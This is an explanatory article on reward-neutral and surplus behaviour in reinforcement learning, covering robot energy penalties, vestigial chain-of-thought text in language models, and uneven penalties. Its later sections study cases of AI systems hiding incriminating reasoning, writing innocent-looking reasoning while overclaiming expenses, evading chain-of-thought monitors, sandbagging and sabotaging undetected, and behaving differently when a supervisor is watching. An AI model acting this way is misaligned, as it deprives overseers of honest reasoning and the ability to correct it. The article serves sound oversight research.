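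The KL penalty in language-model training often penalises divergence from the starting policy, so the explanation could apply there. For the lander, likelier causes are incomplete training and an entropy bonus. If only the fuel charge and an entropy bonus with a weight of 0.01 mattered, the optimal policy would fire a side engine in about 9% of frames and almost never fire the main engine. Continuing the training without the bonus would show whether it was the cause.

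In the version of the lander with adjustable engines, the main engine's fuel penalty is proportional to its power. This linear penalty discourages unnecessary firing but doesn't favour a gentle burn over short bursts at full power. According to Gymnasium's documentation, the best strategy is to fire the engine at full throttle or switch it off.

### Energy use in walking robots

In 2017, DeepMind's simulated humanoids became well known for running with flailing arms. Heess and colleagues rewarded them mainly for forward speed. The humanoids also earned reward for not falling, so some of the flailing may have helped them balance. As with the lander, there was a penalty, in this case for torque, the turning force at each joint, but it was small compared with the rewards for the task.

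Later work gave energy a larger role. In *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021) trained real four-legged robots to move while using little energy. The robots developed different gaits at different speeds, though no gaits had been programmed in advance. On flat ground, these resembled the gaits of horses and sheep. On rough ground, the robots' steps became less regular.

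Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ECO*, measured how much energy a learned walk can waste. They used BRUCE, a humanoid robot 70 cm tall and weighing 4.8 kg. They trained one set of policies with PPO and an ordinary energy penalty in the reward, and another with a fixed energy budget, for example 60 joules for a 24-second walk.

To enforce the budget, the algorithm raises the weight of the energy penalty during training when the robot exceeds its budget and lowers it when the robot uses less. The designer therefore chooses an amount of energy instead of guessing how many points to subtract per joule.

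On the real robot, Huang and colleagues compared both policies with a conventional controller that plans movements from a model of the robot. Each result comes from ten runs of ten seconds.

| Controller | Speed | Motor power |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional planner | 0.124 m/s | 9.12 W |
| PPO with energy penalty | 0.126 m/s | 3.91 W |
| PPO with energy budget | 0.122 m/s | 1.75 W |

The policy with the budget used less than half the power of the other PPO policy while walking at almost the same speed. It kept its knees straighter, stepped more lightly and moved its body up and down less. In simulation, it withstood pushes about as well as the policy with the ordinary penalty.

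The hardware figures probably overstate the advantage somewhat. Huang and colleagues selected runs with similar speeds from a larger set, and power varied widely between runs. In the training simulator, with a target speed of 0.1 m/s, the difference was smaller, at 2.20 W against 3.13 W.

The search for a suitable energy budget gives further evidence of surplus effort. A PPO policy learned to walk at 0.1 m/s using about 100 joules per 24-second attempt. With a 60-joule budget, the robot learned to stay upright for a similar time with the same amount of training. About 40% of the original energy was therefore unnecessary for staying upright at that speed, though this wasn't apparent from the gait.

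All the PPO baselines included some energy penalty, so this experiment compares different ways of discouraging energy use. It doesn't show what BRUCE would do if nothing discouraged it. Small penalties failed to reduce energy use, while large ones made the robot unstable and prone to falling.

An energy penalty didn't by itself make BRUCE walk naturally. Its gait looked unnatural when Huang and colleagues removed a separate requirement that its left and right sides move symmetrically. Fu and colleagues, by contrast, found natural gaits in four-legged robots. An energy penalty removes movements that waste energy, but an odd-looking gait may waste very little.

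### Do humanoids need to swing their arms?

BRUCE's arms stayed fixed during these experiments, so the results provide no evidence about unused limbs. Other humanoid studies suggest that seemingly unnecessary arm movements may help a robot walk.

A leg swinging forward tends to twist the body. Swinging the opposite arm counteracts the twist, so the feet resist less of it. *Learning Humanoid Arm Motion via Centroidal Momentum Regularized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a reward based on this rotation, or angular momentum. The trained robot swung its arms naturally while walking and recovered better from pushes, including in tests on real hardware. Someone who knew only that the robot had to walk forwards might have mistaken the arm swing for a surplus habit.

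Arm swing can also appear without a reward of its own. In *Real-World Humanoid Locomotion with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a humanoid learned to swing each arm in time with the opposite leg. Its reward included terms for saving energy, so the swing may have saved more energy than it used. But the swing could also be waste that the energy terms were too weak to remove, since the lander's surplus movement survived a weak fuel penalty. Retraining the robot with stronger and weaker energy terms would help to distinguish these explanations. As the terms get stronger, the swing should shrink if it is waste and persist if it saves energy.

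*Humanoid Parkour Learning* (2024) includes a more direct test. Its reward discouraged unnecessary arm movement, yet the robot still swung its right arm widely when it jumped onto an obstacle, apparently to keep its balance. In a separate test, a human operator took control of the arms and waved them while the policy controlled the rest of the body. The robot stayed upright, although it had never encountered this in training.

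This resembles tying down the arm of the button-pressing robot to see whether its return changes. It shows that the policy can sometimes stay upright without controlling the arms, but the arm swing may still be useful during a jump, where balance is harder. A fair test would fix the arms during the jump and compare success rates, energy use and falls.

### What a penalty can cost

A penalty for movement can prevent a policy from learning the task. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for reaching a distant target and loses 0.05 points in each attempt in which it moves. Early in training, it reaches the target in only 1% of those attempts. Moving therefore earns −0.04 points on average and keeping still earns 0, so training favours keeping still. A skilled robot that reached the target 90% of the time would average 0.85 points, but this robot may stop moving before it acquires that skill.

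Seyde and colleagues observed this problem in simulated tasks that gave reward only occasionally. When force was heavily penalised, policies that could choose small forces learned to use little force and ended with returns near zero. Policies restricted to full force in either direction solved the same tasks. All their actions received the same penalty, so it gave them no reason to prefer one action to another, and their large movements helped them find the reward. However, they kept using unnecessary force, and being penalised for it, after learning the task.

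The Roller Champions agents that stopped acting when their developers switched on penalties may have had a similar problem. Ho and colleagues' adjustable penalty reduces this risk because it stays small until the agent plays well. A developer can also start training without a penalty and add one later, but the policy must still sample quieter movements to learn that they work.

Even after a policy has learned the task, too large a penalty can suppress useful movement. When Seyde and colleagues added penalties for effort and abrupt changes, the four-legged runner could get less of its original reward, and the smoother gaits were only slightly more robust to disturbances. Huang and colleagues tested another method on the robot BRUCE. A low penalty setting failed to keep the robot within its energy limit, while a setting ten times higher kept it within the limit but made the attempt end sooner.

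The form of the penalty matters as well as its size. A joint's mechanical power is its torque multiplied by its speed of rotation. Power is positive when the motor drives the movement and negative when the motor resists it, as when a leg absorbs the impact of a step. Huang and colleagues penalised the absolute value of power, so 6 watts of braking was penalised as much as 6 watts of pushing.

*Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) argues against penalising negative work because a humanoid needs to absorb energy to stay stable. Its additional penalty applies only to positive work, which avoids discouraging useful braking. However, a robot could still brake unnecessarily without incurring that penalty.

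A movement may also be wasteful in one setting and necessary in another. Lifting the feet high wastes energy on a flat floor, but a robot has to do it to climb stairs. Huang and colleagues suggest relaxing the energy limit when the robot detects stairs ahead, so that training on flat ground doesn't remove a movement the robot will need.

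## Leftover reasoning text in language models

Surplus behaviour is easier to test in language models than in robots. A researcher can delete, reword or replace any part of a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning text it writes before its final answer, and measure the effect on the answer. Holding a robot's arm still also changes how its body balances, which makes the effect of a surplus arm movement hard to isolate.

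Under RLVR the checker usually scores only the final answer, so the text can affect the return only by changing that answer. Given a prompt x, the model writes text c with probability π(c | x) and then chooses an answer that may depend on both. If V(c) is the chance of a correct answer after text c, the average push on the text is

E[(V(c) − b) ∇log π(c | x)]

where b is the baseline. Suppose a model reasons carefully half the time and carelessly half the time, and answers correctly after 90% of the careful texts and 60% of the careless ones. The mean is 0.75, so careful text has an average advantage of +0.15 and careless text −0.15. If the model later becomes able to answer correctly 99% of the time after either, the average push is zero. The choice between the two styles is then reward-neutral, even if careful reasoning was once essential.

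### From useful reasoning to leftover text

Caleb Biddulph's 2025 essay *Vestigial reasoning in RL* explains why he no longer assumes that training will make every token of a chain of thought useful. Its main example is a model that earns reward for approving loans for Canadians and rejecting them for Americans, a rule that the prompt doesn't mention.

At first, the model approves some Canadians by chance, after writing about their income or job. Training strengthens both the decision and the text before it. If the model ever wrote that it was approving someone because of their nationality, it would almost certainly go on to make the right decision, so training would strengthen that reasoning too.

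Meanwhile, the network may learn to link nationality to the decision within a single forward pass, the computation that produces one token. Once this link is reliable, reasoning text about nationality earns no more reward than reasoning text about income. Biddulph describes this as a race between explicit and implicit reasoning. The result depends on how often the model reasoned explicitly at the start of training and how quickly the direct link formed.

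The mixture of texts can probably still change after training converges, although he expects it to freeze. A KL penalty continues to pull the text towards the reference policy, and chance can still change it while some answers are wrong.

Biddulph also argues that training strengthens text that correlates with reward, whether or not the text causes the reward. A useless phrase that tends to follow a good calculation, for instance, will appear more often in successful attempts, but only because of the calculation. A whole chain of thought on a single prompt, however, can't correlate with reward without affecting it, because the model samples its answer after the text. If one chain of thought has a higher success rate than another, it must have made a correct answer more likely.

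### Making the loan model answer at once

In *Do models say what they learn?*, Andy Arditi and colleagues trained such a model using GRPO on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, with eight answers per prompt. The model learned the rule within about 150 steps, and its recommendations on 2,000 new applications matched the rule 99.5% of the time. It never gave nationality as a reason. The word "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of its responses, compared with 42.8% before training, mostly where it summarised the application.

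Biddulph predicted that the trained model would no longer need its reasoning. Arditi tested this by forcing the model to begin its response with the recommendation.

| Condition | Agreement with the rule |
|---|---|
| Reasoning first | 99.5% |
| Immediate answer, prompt still asks for reasoning | 73.6% |
| Immediate answer, prompt asks only for a recommendation | 81.3% |

Biddulph concludes that the network can usually follow the rule without the reasoning text. But there are only two possible recommendations, and half of the applicants are Canadian, so a model that ignored nationality would still agree with the rule about 50% of the time. Relative to that baseline, the model kept 48% of its learned advantage with the original prompt and 63% with the modified one.

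The drop may have occurred because the reasoning contributed something to the decision, or because the model had never answered immediately in training. Biddulph favours the second explanation. Changing the prompt recovered 7.7 percentage points, so the format matters, but 18.2 points remain unexplained. A further test could train the model to answer immediately on an unrelated task and then repeat the loan test. This would make the format familiar without teaching the nationality rule again.

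Another test by Arditi and colleagues counts against calling the text vestigial. They took 1,200 responses whose reasoning didn't mention nationality, switched the applicant's nationality in the prompt, kept the reasoning unchanged and let the model choose again. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, even though the rule now required the opposite. The recommendations mostly followed the reasoning text, although it left out nationality, the actual reason for the decision. Given two applicants who differed only in nationality, the model treated the same $1,090 shortfall as a minor concern for the Canadian and a serious risk for the American.

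These results are consistent with each other if the model mostly bases its decision on the reasoning text when there is one, and otherwise decides directly from the prompt, less reliably. Deleting the text tests how well the model decides without it, while changing the prompt and keeping the text fixed tests how much the model normally relies on it. The loan model did rely on its reasoning text, though it could partly do without it.

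The experiment also can't show that training leaves unnecessary text in place when there is no incentive to keep it. The model could earn up to 0.5 of a possible 3 points for using the required format, which included a reasoning section, so omitting that section could lower its return. The training also included a KL penalty. The model could change what it wrote in the reasoning section much more freely than it could drop the section.

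That content did change when Arditi and colleagues tried other rules. After training, the model tended to use an attribute openly more often if doing so had correlated with correct answers before training, and less often if it had correlated with wrong ones. For example, one rule approved only applicants whose expenses exceeded their income. A model that reasons openly about income would at first reject these people, so texts that played down income did better. Such texts probably helped the model early in training by keeping it from the obvious wrong conclusion, although Biddulph says they don't help it. That early benefit makes them a good candidate for vestigial behaviour in the strict sense.

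### Six explanations for strange text

The loan model's reasoning was misleading but easy to read, whereas other models sometimes write text that hardly resembles language. A sample from OpenAI's o3 includes the words "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow" and repeats several of them many times. 1a3orn lists six possible causes, which may act together, and suggests evidence that could distinguish between them.

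| Explanation | What the strange text would be | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Better language | An efficient way to reason | Removing it greatly lowers performance |
| Spandrel | An accidental companion of good reasoning | Removing it has little or no effect |
| Context refresh | Filler that breaks up a repetitive line of thought | It comes in large blocks, and removing it does some harm |
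| Deliberate obfuscation | A way to hide reasoning from human readers | It increases when people are likely to be checking |
| Natural drift | A random change in language | Training the model to write normally costs nothing |
| Conflicting shards | Two learned procedures interfering with each other | It appears on unusual combinations of topics |

Compared with ordinary text, o3 used "marinade" 8,344 times as often on science problems but only 6,943 times as often on alignment puzzles, where hiding its reasoning would have mattered more. This counts against obfuscation as the reason it used the word. Natural drift can't be the whole explanation either if writing normally lowers performance. A commenter on the post quotes DeepSeek's report that rewarding its R1 model for keeping to one language made it perform slightly worse.

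In evolutionary biology, a *spandrel* is a feature that arose as a by-product of something else. In 1a3orn's version, a model happens to repeat a word after some good reasoning. The attempt succeeds, so training strengthens both the reasoning and the repetition. But as with the redundant search, shared credit doesn't favour the repetition on average, so a spandrel arises only by luck, or when the model already tends to repeat itself and the training method favours common responses.

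Another comment on the post quotes a Meta paper about a coding model. Gibberish usually earned less reward and became rarer early in training, but it could become more common later, after some attempts containing it succeeded. The early decline shows that training initially penalised gibberish through its effect on the outcome. The later increase is consistent with the spandrel hypothesis, but also with the model having found some use for the gibberish.

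### What happens when the strange text is removed

In 2025, Jose ran a version of the removal test on 14 models, using difficult science questions. All the reasoning models except Anthropic's Claude models sometimes wrote illegible reasoning, then returned to readable prose for the final answer. When Jose restricted reasoning to its legible parts, accuracy fell by 53%. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* cites this study as evidence that illegible text can matter.

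Jose cut off the reasoning of one model, QwQ, where it first became illegible and made the model answer from what came before. The large drop in performance suggests that the illegible text does something, but the cut also removed any readable steps after that point. A model stopped halfway through a problem would probably do worse however clearly it wrote. Cutting fully legible reasoning at the same point would show how much of the drop came from stopping early.

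Jose also sampled 100 answers to each question and checked whether answers with legible reasoning were correct more often. The average correlation between legibility and correctness was only 0.061. Comparing answers to the same question controls for difficulty, because the models wrote less legibly on harder questions, which they would also get wrong more often.

Deletion compares the strange text with no text at all, while resampling compares it with what else the model might have written. Suppose a model can do a calculation equally well in clear English or in garbled shorthand. Deleting either version would lower accuracy, but replacing one with the other wouldn't change the expected return. The reward therefore wouldn't bring the model back to clear English once it had drifted into shorthand.

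The near-zero correlation is an average across questions. Legibility correlated with success on some questions and with failure on others, so style may have affected success on some of them.

### Training models to write nonsense

*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* describes attempts to produce illegible reasoning by training two small models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, on mathematics problems using GRPO.

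Raising the sampling temperature worked best. The temperature T divides the logits before the softmax, so a higher T makes unlikely tokens more common. At T = 1, a token whose logit is 10 below that of the most likely token is e⁻¹⁰ times as likely to be sampled. At T = 1.5 the factor is e⁻⁶·⁷, about 28 times as large.

With T = 1.5 and a small entropy bonus, several runs on school-level problems kept or improved their accuracy while nonsense tokens accumulated. Little or no nonsense appeared at T = 1.3 or without the bonus, but on a larger set of problems it appeared at T = 1.5 even without the bonus.

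In one example, fragments of computer code and several foreign scripts interrupted a calculation about saving for a phone, but the steps needed for the answer were still there in plain English. The model seemed to have learned to ignore the fragments, which suggests how a penalty can fade during training. At first, nonsense makes mistakes more likely, so training discourages it. As the model gets better at ignoring nonsense, each stray token does less harm, and training discourages it less. After long training at a sampling temperature of 1.5, the 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote some nonsense even when sampled at a temperature of 1, and still answered correctly.

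The same odd words, including "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", appeared in independent runs with different random seeds. Chance alone would probably have produced different words each time, so something in the starting model or the training method must have made these words more likely. The project didn't establish what it was.

Nonsense text that first appears by accident may later become useful. A commenter on the project expects longer training to give it a function, because a model that sometimes uses the text already in its context should get at least as much reward as one that always ignores it. 1a3orn similarly suggests that a spandrel, a by-product that training did not select for, could later become a context refresh and eventually part of the reasoning.

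The project also reversed the usual KL penalty, rewarding models for moving away from the reference policy. Many models then solved the problem in readable English and added hundreds of repeated punctuation marks at the end. The punctuation didn't improve the answer, but it was an easy way to earn the reward for being different, so it wasn't reward-neutral. Models trained this way at a sampling temperature of 0.3 often stayed legible because they rarely sampled strange tokens, which left training with little nonsense to reinforce.

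### Measuring whether the answer depends on the text

Deleting part of a chain of thought leaves the model with a text unlike those it saw in training. Another approach, credited to Fabien Roger in the project on legibility, is to train one copy of the original model on the unedited texts and another on the same texts with the gibberish deleted. Each copy would then be trained on the kind of text it is tested with, so unfamiliarity would no longer distort the comparison. If both copies performed equally well, the gibberish probably contributed little.

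*Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) proposes three measures that take less compute. Each compares the probability of the model's answer before and after a change to its reasoning.

| Measure | Change to the reasoning | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Remove it | The answer stays about as likely, so the model may have settled on it beforehand |
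| Paraphrasability | Reword it | The answer becomes less likely, so the wording may contain a code |
| Substantivity | Replace it with irrelevant text of the same length | The answer stays about as likely, so the content may not matter |

The substantivity measure can detect when reasoning text helps only by giving the model more computation, which deleting the text cannot. Each extra token gives the network another forward pass, so even meaningless text can help. Pfau and colleagues showed in 2024 that models can learn to maintain their performance with rows of dots in place of reasoning.

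If p is the answer's probability with the original reasoning and q its probability without it, the necessity score is

(log p − log q) / −(log p + log q)

A score near 0 means that removing the reasoning text makes little difference to the answer, and a score near 1 means that the answer depends heavily on the text. The formula can exaggerate small changes when the model is nearly certain. If removing the reasoning lowers the answer's probability from 0.90 to 0.20, the score is 0.88. If the probability falls only from 0.99 to 0.90, the score is still 0.83, although the model would almost always give the same answer.

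To check the measures, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned copies of a 7-billion-parameter model to each show a different fault. One copy received the correct answer in its prompt and then wrote a justification for it. Another wrote its reasoning in a fixed code, and a third wrote about an unrelated puzzle before answering. They used puzzles on which another model scored 15% to 18% without reasoning and at least 92.5% with it.

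Each measure generally detected its intended fault, but at different points in training, and the signal for coded reasoning sometimes faded later. The test cases came from supervised fine-tuning on deliberately faulty examples. Leftover text from reinforcement learning may be less clear-cut, particularly if a model can reach the answer either through the text or directly, as the loan model seems to. Necessity would then be low even though the text normally determines the answer.

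### What a length penalty would remove

In a comment on Biddulph's essay, Ryan Greenblatt objected that useless text would mostly disappear given a strong length penalty, familiar inputs and a reward that otherwise judged only the outcome. He suspected that Biddulph's examples all came from unfamiliar inputs or from training that also judged the reasoning. He was not surprised that models such as DeepSeek's R1 reasoned at excessive length, because they were trained without a length penalty.

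A length penalty reduces the reward for surplus text. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and each token subtracts 0.0001. A 200-token passage then subtracts 0.02, so it increases the expected reward only if it raises the success rate by more than 2 percentage points, which a useless passage never does. But a KL penalty can keep a useless passage in most answers. With the β of 0.04 used in the loan experiment, a passage that appears in 90% of the reference policy's answers would still appear in about 85% of the optimal policy's answers. Greenblatt's condition that the length penalty be strong therefore matters.

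Biddulph agreed that a length penalty would probably remove vestigial reasoning, but he advised against using one for that purpose. The penalty also rewards shortening text that the model needs. In the same example, compressing a necessary 200-token calculation into 40 tokens of private shorthand reduces the penalty by 0.016, nearly as much as deleting 200 useless tokens. Once the useless text is gone, compression is the main way left to save tokens. Biddulph worried that this could encourage *steganography*, in which ordinary-looking text carries hidden information. He suggested that paraphrasing each sentence during training might prevent it.

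Biddulph also saw some value in the leftover text. The loan model's existing text gives clues, though unreliable ones, about how it once approached such applications, and a length penalty would probably lead it to write no reasoning at all. He compared these texts to fossils, which are informative even though they don't match living animals.

Evidence that length pressure creates hidden reasoning is limited. In a comment on *OpenAI detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models*, Biddulph noted that an OpenAI model had dropped words such as "the" and "is", and called this a possible precursor to steganography. He later judged that part of the comment was overstated. The same model also wrote long, useless attempts at solutions, which would be odd if it were under strong pressure to save space. Biddulph tentatively suggests that the model sometimes ran out of room or time while writing,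 which taught it to drop small words but not to abandon a fruitless approach.

The legibility project tested length pressure directly by giving the 7-billion-parameter model a target number of tokens and reducing its reward more the further it missed the target.

| Token target | Result |
|---|---|
| 10, mixed with prompts that had a target of 500 | About 270 tokens, 86.5% correct |
| 500, in the same run | 88.8% correct, sometimes with an invented second problem as padding |
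| 50 on every prompt, about 30,000 training problems | Often exactly 50 tokens, with little useful calculation |
| Gradually lowered | About 180 tokens, with accuracy down to 47% from a peak of 80% |

None of these runs produced reasoning that was both illegible and useful. The models lost the ability to solve the problems before they found a compressed way to solve them. This is mildly reassuring, but larger models might learn to reason usefully in illegible text. The length target also encouraged padding, because answers that were too short lost reward too.

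Requiring a minimum length can even produce gibberish. One commenter trained a model to forecast events, and its reasoning kept getting shorter because the task was too hard for reasoning to help. When the commenter reduced the model's reward for writing fewer than 800 or more than 1,200 tokens, the text became strange. A wider range of 200 to 1,000 tokens generally left the text normal. This is only an anecdote, since the commenter had deleted most of the logs, but it makes sense. A model that must write 800 tokens and has nothing useful to add will still fill the space, and the length penalty doesn't restrict what it writes.

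### Leaving the reasoning unjudged

Developers could remove leftover text by having a grader read the reasoning and penalise anything useless or strange. Many safety researchers advise against this because they want to use the reasoning to detect misconduct. A grader that penalises incriminating text may teach a model to leave it out and misbehave anyway. Liu and colleagues cite OpenAI experiments in which this happened. A commenter on Biddulph's essay saw something similar in a model that filed expense claims. The model was rewarded for obtaining more money and penalised for openly planning to lie, and it learned to write innocent-looking reasoning and then overclaim.

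Leaving the reasoning ungraded protects honest text that a grader might have suppressed, but it also protects useless text, because neither affects the reward.

The policy is also easy to break by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses OpenAI's disclosure that graders had seen the reasoning during some training of its recent models. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, including the evidence that this had not damaged *monitorability*, which is how well an observer can predict a model's behaviour from sources such as its reasoning.

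OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* had earlier found that models were easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer, and that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did little overall harm to monitorability. But on some tasks that needed less reasoning, the reasoning became shorter during training and monitorability fell. Biddulph's account would predict this, since a model that can answer directly has less need to write out its reasoning.

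The decline was clearer in GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being caught and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI found no evidence of steganography and thought the risk might be largely confined to tasks requiring little reasoning. It described preserving monitorability as a core goal of its research, but said developers also need ways to audit models without relying on the chain of thought.

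Shorter reasoning can't fully explain the decline in monitorability. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the model's system card reports significantly lower monitorability than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. Astra's reasoning therefore tends to reveal less even when it is as long as its predecessor's. These results are consistent with Astra doing more of the work in the forward pass and with it being better able to control what the text contains, but they don't distinguish between the two.

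Changes in architecture could also make written reasoning less necessary. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) covers claims that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times, letting them compute more before writing each token. Several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until models' reasoning steps became completely opaque. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

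## What happens when penalties are rare or applied unevenly

Training often penalises a behaviour on some occasions but not others. A grader may check one answer in twenty, a safety rule may apply in only one room, or a human trainer may comment only on the worst mistakes. The effect of this *uneven feedback* depends on the average penalty and whether the policy can tell when the penalty will apply.

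### How quickly a rare penalty works

Suppose a behaviour adds g to the return each time it occurs, and training subtracts c for a fraction q of occurrences, with the policy unable to predict which ones. The average effect on the return is g − qc, so training favours the behaviour when g > qc. For example, if skipping a safety check saves a robot 0.02 points and an inspector deducts 0.5 points for each skipped check they catch, the inspector must catch more than 4% of them before training discourages skipping.

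A reward-neutral behaviour has g = 0, so on average any penalty makes it less likely, though perhaps very slowly. Take a policy that chooses between the behaviour, with probability p, and one alternative, using a softmax with a single adjustable logit. The expected return is −pqc, and p changes by p(1 − p) for each unit of change in the logit. An update with step size α therefore changes the logit by −αqc · p(1 − p) on average, and the probability by

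Δp ≈ −αqc · p²(1 − p)²

One factor of p is there because the policy rarely samples a rare behaviour, and the other because the softmax curve is nearly flat close to zero. When p is small, 1 − p is close to 1. A small change Δp changes 1/p by about −Δp/p², so

Δ(1/p) ≈ αqc

With p = 0.01, α = 0.1 and c = 1, halving p means raising 1/p from 100 to 200. This takes about 1,000 updates if training penalises the behaviour every time and 20,000 if it does so 5% of the time. (If each action has its own logit, both logits move and the times halve.)

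| Fall in probability | Updates, penalty every time | Updates, penalty 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% to 10% | 270 | 5,300 |
| 10% to 1% | 950 | 19,000 |
| 1% to 0.1% | 9,000 | 181,000 |

Even a consistent penalty therefore makes a common habit uncommon much faster than it removes the last traces.

In both columns, each penalty lowers the logit by about 0.1 when p is small, so about seven penalties halve p. With one attempt per update, seven penalties take seven occurrences of the behaviour if training always penalises it, but about 139 if training penalises it 5% of the time. A short run may include no penalties at all. For example, a behaviour with a 1% probability per attempt and a 5% chance of being penalised when it occurs has about a 61% chance of never being penalised in 1,000 attempts. In such a run, the penalty has no effect on the policy, just as it has none when the policy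 never samples the behaviour.

A developer can sometimes make up for rare checks with larger penalties, because the average penalty depends only on the probability of a check multiplied by the size of the penalty. GRPO limits this because it normalises rewards within each group of answers. If one answer in a group of 16 is penalised and the other 15 earn equal rewards, the penalised answer has the same advantage, −3.87, whether the penalty is 0.1 or 20.

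A KL penalty can also preserve a rarely penalised habit, however long training lasts. If the KL coefficient β is 0.05 and the reference policy shows the habit 90% of the time, subtracting 1 point from the reward for 5% of its occurrences still leaves the habit at about 77% in the best policy. Subtracting the point every time would almost eliminate it.

Adding penalties during training has had mixed results in language models. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a method that adds penalties for unwanted response patterns as they are found during training. Some common patterns became much rarer once penalised, but others persisted, so the list of penalties tended to grow. When a learned reward model supplied the only feedback, the same patterns stayed common, which the paper takes as a sign that the policy was exploiting them for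 reward. If so, g was positive, and a pattern could persist under any penalty that averaged less than g. Slow unlearning could also explain some of the persistence.

### When the policy can predict the penalty

These calculations change if the policy can tell when skipping will be penalised. Suppose skipping a safety check still saves the robot 0.02 points, but a supervisor watches half of its attempts from where the robot can see her, and deducts 0.5 points for every skipped check she sees.

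| Policy | Average effect on return |
|---|---|
| Always skip | −0.23 |
| Never skip | 0 |
| Skip only when unwatched | +0.01 |

The best policy behaves differently in the two contexts, which psychologists call *discrimination*. If skipping saved nothing, the second and third policies would earn the same reward, so the robot would gain nothing by either skipping or not skipping when unwatched. Whether it skipped when unwatched would then depend on how much updates from watched attempts also changed its behaviour in unwatched ones.

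*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small test of this problem. An agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step. The short route crosses a tile where the agent loses 30 points, but only if a supervisor is present. The supervisor is present in a random half of the episodes, and the agent can see when. Leike and colleagues wanted the agent to take the long route in every episode.

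Two agents trained for a million steps each, one using A2C, a policy gradient method, and the other using Rainbow, a value-based method. Both learned to take the short route when the supervisor was absent. If they had been unable to see the supervisor, crossing the tile would have lost them 15 points on average, so the long route would have been better unless it added more than 15 steps.

The short route saves steps, so this experiment shows discrimination only for a behaviour that is useful when unpunished. It doesn't show what would happen to a useless habit.

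Leike and colleagues suggest randomised inspections, which make penalties unpredictable again. Inspections must still be frequent enough for the expected penalty, qc, to exceed the gain, g. If the long route added four steps, the supervisor would have to inspect more than about 13% of episodes. They also suggest penalising the agent in proportion to the statistical dependence between its actions and the supervisor's presence. In principle, this would discourage the agent from acting differently when supervised, even if the habit doesn't affect its reward.

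Reinforcement learning can also make language models more sensitive to signs of oversight. In *Training Natural Schemers* (2026), trained models showed more awareness of being evaluated when a cue indicated monitoring than when it didn't. The base model showed no such difference. The trained models usually cited the reviewer in the scenario and the consequences of being caught as their reasons for complying, and rarely cited the possibility of a test.

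A habit rewarded in one context can also spread to contexts where nothing corrects it. OpenAI's "Nerdy" reward, for example, encouraged creature words. As these words became more common in training samples with the Nerdy prompt, their frequency rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without it.

A change in shared parameters would produce equal proportional increases. Raising the logit of a rare word by 1 makes the word about 2.7 times as common, whether it started at 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. Reversing the increase under ordinary prompts would require a penalty under those prompts, or a change that carried over from other prompts.

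Reinforcement learning was probably not the only way the creature words spread. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which supervised fine-tuning on outputs containing the words made later models more likely to use them. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and the investigation also found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did.

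OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words such as "goblin" from its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, telling the model to avoid the words. The instruction suppresses the habit without training it away, and OpenAI published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the model to mention goblins again.

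### Replacing an action without penalising it

A supervisor can also prevent a behaviour by overriding it. Suppose someone holds the robot's arm still whenever it starts to wave. If the robot then presses the button, it earns 1 point, the same as if it had chosen to keep still. The override stops the wave without making the choice to wave less rewarding.

What the robot learns depends on the algorithm. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, analyse several methods in settings where the executed action may differ from the one that the policy chose. Q-learning updates its estimate for an executed action towards

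r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next situation and the maximum runs over all actions a′. This target assumes that the agent will be free to take the best next action, even if a supervisor always blocks it. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning therefore converges to the values that would be correct if nobody ever intervened.

Sarsa, a related method, replaces the maximum with the estimate for one next action. If the algorithm uses the action that was actually executed (*empirical Sarsa*), the estimates include the effect of future overrides, and the agent learns to avoid situations where overrides lower its reward. If the algorithm samples the next action from its own policy (*virtual Sarsa*), it ignores overrides, as Q-learning does. Evolution strategies adjust the whole policy according to its total reward, so they account for every effect of an override.

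Langlois and Everitt tested these methods on a task with flawed rewards. The agent chooses to work in a simulation or in reality, but in 10% of episodes it ends up in the other one. Doing the job properly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real attempt and the agent receives −3.

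All 100 training runs of each method produced the same policy. The last column gives the average reward that follows from these rules.

| Method | Usual choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploit | Exploit, but aborted | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit, but aborted | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit, but aborted | 0.6 |
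| Evolution strategies | Reality | Do the job | Exploit | 2.7 |

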